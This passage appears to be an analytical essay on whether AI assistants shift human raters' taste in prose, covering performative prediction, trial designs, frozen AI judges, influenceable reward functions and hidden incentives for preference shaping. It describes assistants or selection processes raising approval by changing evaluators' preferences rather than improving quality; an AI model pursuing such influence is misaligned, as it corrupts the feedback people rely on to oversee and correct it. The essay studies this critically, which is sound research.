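expected judgment = s + b × (prediction of the released model)

The stable signal s does not depend on which model the developer released. The coefficient b measures how strongly judgments follow the model. In Hardt's example, a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the promising ones more prominently, so a high prediction leads people to watch more. If b is negative, people's response works against the prediction, as when drivers all take the recommended route and jam it.

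For an assistant, the prediction could be the reward gap between an answer with a certain flourish and a plain one. Raters never see this gap, but it influences how often the assistant uses the flourish, and reading the flourish may change how much raters like it. Hardt shows that the equation also works for choices between two options if it describes the log-odds, which equal the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula.

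Suppose s is 0.3, b is 0.5, and the first model predicts a gap of 0. After its release, raters have a gap of 0.30, so they choose the flourish about 57% of the time. The next model learns to predict 0.30, and its release raises the gap to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45, so raters choose the flourish about 61% of the time. The model after that predicts 0.45 and raises the gap to 0.525, or about 63%. The gap approaches 0.6, or about 65%, where the models contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, half of the gap.

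Someone who saw only the predictions could calculate b and s from them. The first change is 0.30 and the next is 0.15, so b is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. Subtracting the models' contribution then gives s = 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.3. Three successive models are enough, and the series doesn't have to settle first. The series tends to s/(1 − b) as long as b lies between −1 and 1.

The calculation also requires knowing how the developer trained the models. Many training methods penalise large predictions, which can make a series settle even when the models' influence is strong. In Hardt's basic case, where models predict average scores, a penalty of strength δ (delta) divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With s at 0.3, b at 1.2 and no penalty, the predictions would grow without limit. With δ at 1, they run 0, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.294, and settle at 0.375. The ratio of successive changes is 0.6, which has to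 be multiplied by 1 + δ to recover the true b of 1.2.

Hardt's main conclusion is optimistic. If b is the same for every item, retraining multiplies all the stable signals by the same factor, which changes their size but keeps their order. In his example, clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on the items' quality, and repeated retraining still ends up ranking the items by quality. But each round removes only a tenth of the first model's remaining influence, so removing 90% of it would take 22 rounds.

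The order of preference can change if people respond more strongly to some styles than to others, a case Hardt also works out. Suppose plain answers have a stable signal of 0.4 and a b of 0, while answers with the flourish have a stable signal of 0.3 and a b of 0.5, measured against the same baseline. Plain answers stay at 0.4 and answers with the flourish rise to 0.6, so raters who would have preferred plain answers without the models now prefer the flourish.

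### The same record from different causes

The calculation assumes that s never changes, but a taste that is "stable" in Hardt's sense, meaning independent of the model, can still change over time. Suppose b is 0, so models have no effect on taste, and raters' taste for the flourish rises from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.525, perhaps because the style is coming into fashion. Each new model learns the current taste, so the predictions are again 0, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.525. The ratio of changes is still 0.5, so the method would wrongly attribute half of the final taste to the models.

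The table shows what s would have to be in each round to produce the same record under four values of b.

| Model's prediction | Raters' gap after release | s if b = 0.5 | s if b = 0.25 | s if b = 0 | s if b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.30 | 0.413 | 0.525 | 0.615 |

In the last column, the models are making people like the flourish less while some other influence makes it popular. From records of approval alone, we cannot tell whether models increase or decrease a taste. A longer record would not help, because any value of b fits if s is defined as whatever remains after subtracting b times each prediction.

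Hardt notes that when s or b changes from round to round, the ratios isolate b only with further restrictions on how the two can change. A longer record could show that s and b were not both constant, since the ratios would then usually differ. But equal ratios wouldn't prove that both were constant, because a fashion that spreads quickly and then levels off can also produce them. Real records also contain sampling error, which matters more as the changes shrink. If sampling error raised the last gap in the table from 0.525 to 0.545, the estimate of b from the last two changes would rise from 0.5 to 0.63.

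Keeping a log of what each model predicted doesn't solve the problem either. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that if a single model always gives the same prediction for the same case, the effect of its predictions cannot be uniquely identified from such records. For example, a bank that charges every applicant of a certain kind a high interest rate never learns how often such people would default at a low one. The paper also describes three situations in which the effect can be recovered, and the simplest is that the predictions contain some randomness. The equivalent for taste is to choose at random what each person reads.

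### Random exposure, then the same saved answers

Researchers could randomly assign people to use assistants that differ only in how often they use the flourish, then have everyone judge the same saved answers blind some months later. In the example, one group might keep the first model, with a prediction of 0, while the other gets its successor, with a prediction of 0.30. If b is 0.5 and s is constant, the groups will have gaps of 0.30 and 0.45. The difference of 0.15, divided by the 0.30 difference between the models, gives b = 0.5. If taste changed independently of the models, both groups will have gaps of 0.45 and b is 0. Fashion, news and the season affect both groups alike, so they cancel out in the difference between the groups.

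Such a trial would measure how a given amount of exposure affects participants' taste. Combined with the record, the result would also show how much taste had moved for other reasons. If the trial gave a b of 0.25, for instance, that amount would be in the matching column of the table. Combining the two assumes that a few months in a trial affect people as much as a model generation does in ordinary life.

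An experiment on faces has much the same design. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 US adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see more candidates with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces that other people had rated as highly attractive. Everyone then evaluated the same final set of candidates, shown with photographs of real people. Participants who had seen the AI faces rated these final candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and advanced fewer of them to an interview. Seeing retouched photographs had no such effect.

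This is good evidence that exposure to AI output can change people's judgments of something else. But the exposure made participants judge real faces more harshly, which doesn't show that they had come to like AI faces more. The effect may also come from seeing very attractive people, whether or not AI made the pictures. Alvero and colleagues cite older experiments in which photographs of attractive people had a similar effect. This kind of contrast effect could fade within hours, but a change in taste can affect the next model only if it lasts until someone collects the ratings.

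With prose, the choice of comparison text could make the results misleading. If one group reads clear AI answers and the other reads muddled human ones, the AI group may learn to expect clarity rather than to like AI style. To separate these effects, a third group could read AI answers after an editor has removed their characteristic habits. People in the low-exposure group will also read AI text outside the trial, which will make the estimate of b too small.

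Giving the final ratings also exposes people to more of what they are rating. One member of Zamaraeva's team, while labelling uses of "rather than" and similar constructions, found them more annoying after seeing more of them. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore plan to start new annotators with short sessions, and suggest varying how many examples people see before the ones whose ratings count. In a trial of taste, a long rating session could similarly lead both groups to develop the same dislike, hiding a difference that existed at the start.

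Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for a shift of this general kind in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). In their experiment with 388 participants, GPT-4 asked some people about their preferences for up to five minutes, while others only wrote theirs down. The topics were which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Participants then answered a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared the two groups' answers and found no sign that talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's preferences.

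The result is reassuring only about large, immediate effects. Each combination of topic and method had 20 to 30 people. A comparison of 25 people who wrote their preferences down with 75 who talked to GPT-4 would, more often than not, fail to find a statistically significant difference on any one question even if there were a 20-point shift. Combining many questions helps if the answers all shift the same way. The experiment also tested opinions on particular subjects after a single conversation, not taste in prose after months of reading.

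### Delayed retests

Researchers can test whether an effect lasts by having both groups judge the saved pairs again some weeks after the exposure ends. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes a small experiment of this type, in which 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days, some of them with ChatGPT. The students who used ChatGPT performed better while they had it, but returned to their baseline without it on day 7 and in a follow-up on day 30. Their ideas also became more alike, and stayed so after ChatGPT was gone. However, the experiment measured what the students produced, and they may not have liked it any better.

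People are also inconsistent when nothing has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had at first found one answer much better, but 59% where they had found it only slightly better. Ten people are too few for precise figures, but the lower figure is probably more relevant because preferences about style are usually slight.

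People can change their answers even when their tastes stay the same. If people pick the answer they favour 80% of the time on each occasion, they make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. One person's changed answer is therefore almost no evidence that their taste has changed. Averages over many people are more useful because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

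Retesting only selected pairs of answers can make taste seem to change when it hasn't, because people don't always choose the same answer twice. Suppose researchers want to know whether people still like the AI-sounding answers they chose in January, and show them only those pairs in March. If 68% choose the same answer again, liking for AI style seems to have fallen from 100% to 68%. Retesting only the pairs in which people first rejected the AI-sounding answer would produce an equally false rise. Researchers have to retest all the pairs and give the same retest to a comparison group, because taste may also change for other reasons between the two dates.

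### People with little and much exposure

Comparing people who already differ in how much AI text they read is cheaper than running an experiment, and it can cover years of use instead of months. It shows whether exposure and taste are associated. The main danger is that people who like AI prose choose to read more of it, which could produce an association even if the reading didn't change their taste.

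Suppose half of all people choose chatty answers 60% of the time, the other half choose them 40% of the time, and exposure has no effect on anyone. If 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second use an assistant heavily, heavy users will choose chatty answers 56% of the time and light users 44%. That 12-point difference comes entirely from who chose to use the assistant heavily.

Groups that differ in exposure to AI text usually differ in other ways too. Even if the trained writers whom Chakrabarty and colleagues tested had read less AI text than the general readers, their literary training could still explain why the two groups disagreed. Adjusting for education, age and occupation removes only the differences that researchers measured.

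A study that follows the same raters as their exposure grows avoids comparing different kinds of people, but other things can change along with exposure. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that the longer raters are exposed to the content they label, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers. It notes that such a trend could show exposure is the cause only if the study design separates exposure from changes in the tasks. A rater who moves from coding questions to requests for personal advice may start to favour warmer answers simply because the new questions call for them.

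A stronger comparison uses people whose exposure changed for a reason unrelated to their taste, such as employees who get an assistant because their firm happened to renew a software contract early. They should still judge the saved answers before and after the assistant arrives, to show any earlier difference in taste.

### Staggered releases

Companies often release a model to some countries or groups of customers before others. Suppose people in an early country chose answers in the new model's style 50% of the time before the release and 56% six months later, while in a country still waiting for the model, the share rose from 48% to 51% over the same period. The early country's rise was 3 points larger. If both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, those 3 points are the effect of earlier access.

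The main weakness of comparing countries with different launch dates is the assumption that taste would have changed at the same rate in each without the launch. A company may launch first where enthusiasm is growing fastest, and taste there might have changed faster anyway. Several rounds of judgments from before the launch would show whether taste had been changing at similar rates. The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of the assistant, because a launch also brings news coverage.

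The delay also has to keep people in the late country from encountering the style before they get the model. Emails, articles and podcasts from the early country can expose them to it, which would make the effect look smaller. Researchers can check whether the gap between the countries narrows once the late country gets the model. If an unrelated fashion in the early country had caused the gap, we would not expect it to narrow at that moment.

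If a company randomly chooses which users get a new model first, the staggered release is also a very large randomized trial of exposure to that model. But the trial measures the effect of the whole model, including its speed, accuracy and tone. To isolate the effect of one stylistic habit, the company would have to release two versions that differ only in that habit.

### How many ratings a trial would need

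The effect that matters for training may be much smaller than the effect a typical experiment can detect. For a comparison between two equally large groups, a standard approximation of the number of ratings in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that choose a certain style. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many ratings.

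Nobody knows how much AI text affects raters' taste, so the table illustrates the formula with the preference Juzek and Ward measured for word-heavy abstracts, the two explanations of the flourish series, and the 63% result from the picture game with synonyms. The last column multiplies the number of ratings by four, for reasons given below.

| Shares in the two groups | Difference | Ratings per group, if independent | Ratings per group, with repeated raters |
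|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52.4% | 2.4 points | 6,800 | 27,000 |
| 57.4% and 61.1% | 3.6 points | 2,900 | 12,000 |
| 50% and 63% | 13 points | 230 | 900 |

The formula treats every rating as independent, but researchers usually collect many ratings from each person, and 20 ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of 20 people. Juzek and Ward's standard error, for example, is about 1.6 points, twice what 4,039 independent ratings would give, so the variance is about four times as large. A trial with the same problem would need about 27,000 ratings per group to detect a 2.4-point difference, or roughly 1,400 people per group giving 19 ratings each.

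The multiplier would depend on the design. Part of the extra uncertainty in Juzek and Ward's estimate came from differences between the pairs of abstracts, and these would largely cancel if both groups judged the same pairs. Having everyone judge some pairs before the exposure, as participants did in the experiment on faces, would also remove much of the variation between people.

Other errors don't shrink as more raters take part. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that when working conditions put many raters in the same emotional state, their judgments share an error instead of varying independently. Similarly, if everyone in the high-exposure group works for one contractor that changes its instructions halfway through, thousands of further ratings will contain the same shift. Researchers can reduce this risk by randomly assigning people to exposure groups within each workplace.

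### An AI judge as an unchanging rater

A frozen AI judge, meaning a model its developer no longer updates, cannot get used to a style or tire of it, so it could serve as a fixed point of comparison. It is useful only when the answers change, because its verdict on the same saved answers would stay the same. The answers did change at Chatbot Arena, where voters may have rejected more of them because their questions had become harder. A frozen judge could grade every month's answers by one standard. If people rejected more answers while the judge's grades stayed level, a change in the voters would become a more likely explanation.

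Companies replace their judges with newer models, and the new judge may have learned the same habits as the assistants it grades. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether assistant training makes a model prefer predictable writing. They used OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of open models with about seven billion parameters, whose developers published versions from before, between and after the stages of training. Each version wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

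To measure how predictable each story was, the researchers ran it through another language model and recorded the probability that model assigned to each next word or word fragment. Higher probabilities mean a less surprising story. When the scoring model came from the other family, stories by the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7% to 9% less surprising than stories by the untrained version. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%.

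When the trained judges chose which story was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point in every case. That estimate is uncertain because there were only ten story prompts, and the upper limit is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. With λ at 0.05, approval training would turn a 5-point shift, from 50% to 55%, into a 55-fold rise in the odds of the favoured style.

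Each pair also compared stories from two different stages of training, so a preference for less predictable stories looks the same as a preference for stories by better-trained writers. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build pairs that differed only in predictability, but their methods either failed to make stories less predictable or made too many of them incoherent. In one story, a river that appeared on a map was missing from the same map a sentence later. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the feared shift, and they give an upper limit on its size.

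Training did change other habits of the judges. When asked which story was better, the fully trained OLMo-2 judge favoured shorter stories more strongly than its untrained version did, and the fully trained Zephyr judge favoured longer ones more strongly. If assistants' answers grew longer from one model generation to the next, the OLMo-2 judge would tend to rate them lower and the Zephyr judge higher, even though neither judge had changed. The wording of the question mattered even more. When asked which story was more creative, one version of Zephyr chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

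These judges also often failed to detect when a story had been swapped for one that answered a different prompt, choosing the right story only 50% to 70% of the time. They could therefore miss the failures that harder questions cause, which Arena might need a judge to catch. Larger models may do better, but a researcher would need to check that before treating a judge's level grades as evidence about the voters.

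A judge that cannot change still has the preferences it learned in training. Even before assistant training, the OLMo-2 judge slightly favoured predictable stories, by about 2.6 points on an average pair, while Zephyr at the same stage showed no clear preference. A judge trained on raters' choices from 2025 would also learn any tastes that models had created by then. If it still agreed with human raters two years later, that would suggest their taste had changed little since 2025, but it would not show what their taste would have been without assistants.

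A reward model fitted only to judgments from before ChatGPT would avoid that problem. If its choices differed from those of present-day raters, taste might have changed since 2022. But the reward model could also be wrong about styles that were rare in its training data, and many of the styles in question became common only later. Asking present-day raters to judge the old answers would help separate these explanations, because the reward model was trained on answers like those. This comparison would still measure drift from every cause, so isolating the part caused by models would again require people with different exposure to them.

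## Whether shaping the raters' taste counts as gaming

If assistants teach people to like what assistants write, a later assistant in the same style will earn more approval than the first one did, even if its answers are no better by people's original tastes. Gaming a standard means scoring better on a measure without providing more of what the measure was meant to track, so whether the later assistant has gamed the standard depends on what approval is meant to track.

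On one view, good style is whatever readers like, so an assistant that changes their taste and then satisfies it has met the standard. On another view, readers' approval is only evidence of good style. An assistant that changes their taste may then have made that evidence less reliable, just as a painkiller can make a patient feel better without healing the injury.

Each view fits some features of style. Researchers can measure how quickly readers find the main point and whether they remember it a day later, and neither depends on what readers like. Approval is evidence of such qualities, though it can be misleading. A preference for "sofa" over "couch" isn't evidence of anything beyond the preference itself. Many habits of AI prose probably fall in between, such as a flourish that might please readers but slow them down a little.

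### Rewards that an assistant can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a precise way to describe the problem. In the standard mathematical description, an AI system acts, the world changes, and one fixed reward function scores each step. The paper adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same person can therefore rate the same answer highly today and poorly next year.

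Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to if he became a believer.

The two-style illustration is ambiguous in the same way. Style A scores 0.55 and style B scores 0.45 by users' initial taste, but A scores 0 and B scores 1 by their taste after reading mostly B. The framework describes one person, whereas raters are a changing population. Carroll and colleagues think the framework would be easy to adapt to a group's combined preferences, but they leave that for later work.

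### Eight notions of alignment

Anyone who wants an AI system to do what people prefer has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies each answer to an assistant that writes only B, where the alternative is an assistant that writes only A. As in the illustration, users' taste moves 30% of the way towards the assistant's output each round. Without an assistant, users would keep their initial taste and read the two styles equally often.

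| Notion | Taste that scores the answers | Result for an assistant that writes only B |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Users' taste at each moment | Good: averages 0.91 over 20 rounds, against 0.93 for only A |
| Final reward | Users' taste at the end, applied to every round | Good: almost 1, the same as for only A |
| Initial reward | Users' taste at the start | Worse than A: 0.45 against 0.55 |
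| Natural shifts reward | The taste users would have had without the assistant | Worse than A: 0.45 against 0.55 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Users' taste at each moment, but the assistant must not alter its course | Ruled out |
| Myopic reward | Current taste, one round at a time | Worse than A at first, better once taste has shifted |
| Privileged reward | A taste that someone has declared correct | Depends on the choice |
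| ParetoUD | Every taste users could come to have | Ruled out, unless the assistant has large enough other benefits |

Real-time reward can make it worthwhile to change people. Bob's first conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points, but each later one gains 100, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step. In the two-style case, an assistant that wrote A 55% of the time would leave taste unchanged but score only 0.505. Real-time reward therefore strongly favours training users to like a single style, almost regardless of which one.

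Final reward permits even more shaping of people's tastes, because what they wanted beforehand doesn't count at all. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to ordinary approval training, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. Flattery or a confident tone in the answer can then sway raters before they judge it.

Initial reward can lock in whatever people liked when the developer asked, even though it seems safer. In the illustration, users already prefer B after one round, so a developer who waited until then to ask would lock in B. Initial reward also doesn't prevent the system from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into becoming someone who wished it hadn't.

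Natural shifts reward does not hold taste fixed, but it gives an assistant no credit for improving taste beyond what would have happened anyway. It can also still push the would-be poet into poetry. Applying it to prose requires knowing what people would like if assistants had never existed. That is close to Hardt's stable signal, which we cannot learn from approval records alone.

Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, good or bad. In the two-style case, it would require the assistant to keep writing A 55% of the time. It would also forbid an assistant from helping people learn to appreciate clearer prose.

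Myopic reward gives a model no reason to shape users' taste for the sake of later reward, but some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, and a system trained to look only one step ahead isn't penalized for the lost trust. Myopic reward also doesn't prevent taste from drifting as a side effect. In the illustration, the model moves only slightly each round, and after the first round every small step towards B follows users' current taste. Approval training across model generations works much like this if each generation learns from fresh ratings.

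Privileged reward works if someone can identify the right taste. For prose, that might be the taste of the trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, who usually rejected ordinary AI passages, or of the general readers, who slightly preferred them. Picking either group means judging whose taste matters, which is the question privileged reward was supposed to answer.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A system is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if it is at least as good as having no system by every reward function the person could come to have. Among such systems, the developer picks one that no other beats by one of those functions without losing by another. Let x be the share of answers in style A and w a user's taste for A. Compared with reading the two styles equally often, the user gains

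gain = 2 × (x − 0.5) × (w − 0.5)

Users who prefer B lose if x is above one half, and users who prefer A lose if it is below. Since users could come to prefer either, only an even mix passes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the only acceptable choice may be to do nothing.

However, ParetoUD can be too permissive about a useful assistant's style because it compares the whole assistant with having none. Large benefits elsewhere can outweigh a loss from style. The formula's largest possible loss is 0.5, so if an assistant's accuracy and speed were worth more than that to everyone, every mix of styles would pass, including all B.

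Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious, and suggest there may be no definitive one. They also show that the same equations can describe different situations. The numbers for style B could describe people who got used to a clumsy style through repetition, or people who slowly learned to appreciate a clearer one. Most of us would judge those outcomes differently, so we have to judge them by facts that aren't in the equations.

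### Causing, benefiting and being selected

Whether shaping raters' taste counts as gaming depends partly on how the taste changed. A model may cause taste to drift, it may benefit from the drift, and its training may favour models that cause drift. People who complain that AI "manipulates" taste often fail to distinguish these three conditions.

To test whether a system caused a change in a person's θ, Carroll and colleagues compare the course θ took with the course it would have taken if the system had done nothing. A model that causes a drift doesn't necessarily benefit from it. If better assistants made Chatbot Arena's voters harder to please, models caused a drift to their own disadvantage. A model can also benefit from a drift it didn't cause, for example if bullet points come into fashion among office workers for other reasons.

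*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether a behaviour would improve an algorithm's performance from whether training would select for it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data, such as when a news recommender changes what its readers want. An incentive to cause such a change is *present* if doing so would improve the algorithm's performance, *revealed* if the algorithm would learn to do so given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it actually does. An incentive can be present but hidden because training never connects the behaviour with its later reward.

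Ordinary approval training on one round of ratings should hide the incentive to change later raters. The reward model learns from choices people have already made, so an answer can't score higher because of how it later changes their taste. Flattery is different, because it can affect the rating the person is about to give.

Krueger and colleagues tested when such incentives stay hidden. In one task, the learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other perfectly predictable on the next turn. With ordinary training, the learner guessed near zero, as intended. The researchers then kept the same measure of success but added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often learned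 to give up accuracy on one guess to make the next turn easier.

A simulated news service gave similar results. Showing a topic made readers more interested in it, and readers who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Recommenders selected by an outer loop became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers had programmed the readers to change in this way, so the simulation shows that selection can exploit such readers but isn't evidence that real readers are like them. Even without an outer loop, short-sighted training doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore long-term incentives. In another task, a common learning method with no outer loop pursued the long-term incentive in three of the five runs shown.

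Selecting assistant releases by long-run retention could act as an outer loop. Suppose users approve 60% of a plain assistant's answers, both at launch and six months later. A chatty assistant starts at 55%, but its users get used to its manner and approve 70% after six months. A company comparing approval at launch would pick the plain assistant, but if it waited six months, it would pick the chatty one. It would then have selected an assistant for changing its users, even if nobody there intended to. This might happen with warmth, since the warmer models in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased people's intention to seek AI companionship even as the models' appeal faded.

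The six-month comparison would also favour an assistant whose real merits take time to notice. Long-term measures can also expose bad influence. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. So a developer cannot solve the problem only by changing when it measures approval.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, with learners regularly trading places. A company could rotate its candidate assistants among groups of users, so that if one candidate made a group fond of chatty answers, another would benefit. Context swapping largely worked in the simple tasks but not in the news simulation. Rotation also wouldn't reverse the change in users' taste or favor a candidate that had caused less of it.

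Gaming can happen without selection. A thermometer warmed by its own electronics reads too high, although nobody designed it to. The company makes a similar error if exposure has raised approval and it reports the rise as better writing. It could correct for an accidental bias after measuring the effect. Selection is more worrying because it keeps producing new ways to raise the score, including ones nobody has thought to measure.

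### Whether a learned taste counts for less

Economists argued about similar questions long before AI assistants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith disputed the idea that more production must be good because it satisfies wants. He held that urgent wants "must be original with" the person who has them (quoted in Mises Daily's *Galbraith Was Right About Advertising*). He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It would make sense to help him find these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. In a later introduction to the book, Galbraith (1998) added that fashion, social aspiration and imitation help to sustain the wants that production creates.

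By Galbraith's argument, the developer in the two-style example deserves no credit for its rising scores, because the entire gain comes from satisfying a want that the assistant created.

The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that people do learn most of their wants from the society around them, but that this doesn't make those wants unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, yet we still think novels satisfy a real want. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* makes a similar point about the iPad, which nobody wanted before Apple made it.

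Hayek's reply is hard to reject in the case of prose. The users' initial preference for A was learned too, from teachers, newspapers and books, some of whose authors also hoped to sell more writing. If a taste doesn't count because it was learned, the initial taste can't be the standard for judging the final one.

But Hayek also argued that each producer is only one influence among many, so none can determine what consumers want. That was true of novelists, who compete with thousands of others, living and dead, but it is less obviously true of a few assistants that write for hundreds of millions of people, especially if similar training makes them write alike. Hayek's reply also doesn't remove the concern behind Galbraith's demons, that rising output leaves nobody more satisfied if wants grow as fast as people satisfy them. Arena's voters may be an example, since they became harder to please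 while the models on the site improved. The answers may still have become more useful, even if voters weren't any happier with them.

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who come to want what they can get. Its title refers to the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. People don't choose to form them, and they make contentment poor evidence that the available options are good. Carroll and colleagues, who cite Elster, note that it is disputed whether changing preferences are irrational.

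Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country has learned something about the two, while someone who prefers whichever place they happen to live in has adapted. In the two-style illustration, taste is purely adaptive. It reflects what users have read recently and contains no information about which style is better. After two rounds of reading only A, even users who had come to love only B would give A 0.51.

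Researchers could test real readers in the same way. One group would read A for some months and then B for some months, and another would read them in the opposite order. If each group ended up preferring the style it had read last, readers would mostly be adapting. If both preferred A, they would probably have learned something about the two styles, and a developer would have good reason to trust their approval.

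Adaptation is most troubling when people come to accept serious hardship. A reader who gets used to bullet points may have lost very little, and if the new style is as easy to understand as the old one, it is hard to say what the reader has lost. The case for intervention is stronger when the new style is measurably worse in some way, as when AI paragraphs made the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seem more extreme.

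These arguments suggest that changing people's taste isn't gaming in itself. It becomes gaming when approval rises, the qualities that approval was supposed to indicate don't improve, and the developer counts the rise as an improvement.

### Signs of illegitimate influence

People may object to how an influence works even when no quality suffers. Four signs of an objectionable influence are often proposed, though none is decisive alone: it is concealed, it leaves people with fewer alternatives, it is concentrated in a few suppliers, and people reject it when they learn where their taste came from.

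Concealment is a weak sign of gaming when the influence is on taste in prose style. Few participants in the picture game with synonyms noticed the chatbot's influence, but people also pick up accents and idioms from friends without noticing, and nobody has hidden anything from them. Concealment requires someone who knows about the influence and keeps quiet. A company would be concealing it if its own tests showed that a style won approval because raters were used to it, and the company presented the gain as better writing. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, treats secrecy as often, though not always, a signal of an unfair process. That passage is about gaining power, but the same caution makes sense here.

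Loss of alternatives is easier to observe. In the illustration, a user would see A only about once in 3,000 answers by round 10. People who rarely see A are unlikely to find out whether they would still like it, and raters cannot choose it if no candidate answer uses it. For now, readers can find other styles in older books and in much current writing, and ChatGPT's tone controls offer some choice within one product. A developer could also preserve alternatives by including a few answers in less common styles among those it shows raters.

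Concentration makes any influence matter more, but doesn't make it wrong. A national school curriculum also shapes the taste of millions, but parents and voters can argue about it in public, whereas few users have a say in an assistant's default style. Concentration also weakens Hayek's defence, which relies on competing influences to keep any one producer from determining taste.

The most direct test for gaming seems to be whether people reject a taste once they know how they acquired it, since this lets the people whose taste has changed decide. Researchers could tell people how they came to like a style and then ask whether they still want it. Anthropic applies a similar standard to dependence on Claude, accepting the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection".

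But people may reject a style only because they believe it came from AI, as Haverals and Martin's experiment with swapped author labels suggests. A fairer test would also explain how school and newspapers shaped people's earlier taste, and let them reread both styles before deciding. Even then, someone might reasonably keep a taste despite disliking where it came from, as people do when they still like a song they know from an advertisement.

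Loss of alternatives is probably the most useful of these signs in practice. Outsiders can measure it without knowing anyone's intentions, and as long as alternatives remain, people can correct a taste they regret.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

Both companies' published norms address influence on people, but the clearest passages concern manipulation and opinions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines manipulation as attempting to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Repeated reading may well change people's taste in a way that bypasses reasoning, since they seldom notice it. But a model that writes in its usual style isn't attempting to change anyone, so this drift would not count as manipulation under that definition.

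In the document, Anthropic also asks Claude to protect users' independent thinking, because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It wants Claude to favour approaches that avoid excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". The passage is about views, but the reasoning about scale applies equally to style. Elsewhere, Anthropic says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. That is a reason not to select models by retention alone, since users may return out of habit rather than because the model is valuable to them.

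OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the use of the company's models for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. It also says that humanity should be in control of how AI behaviours are shaped. The ban covers uses of a model, but raters' taste could change gradually without anyone using a model for that purpose. The principle of human control is more relevant, because if earlier models shape raters' choices, humans have less independent control over later models than the ratings suggest.

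OpenAI also chooses a default manner, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as warm, empathetic and helpful, with guidance on formatting. It says that the conversational style can be adapted. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. Publishing a default style makes its influence harder to conceal, though it doesn't make that influence legitimate. Researchers can also use the published description to decide which features to measure before a release, then check afterwards whether people's taste has moved towards them.

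Forbidding assistants to change anyone's taste would be a poor response. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often favour the former, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. For prose, that would mean letting readers discover new styles through an assistant while ensuring that no release wins because it made readers harder to satisfy with anything else.
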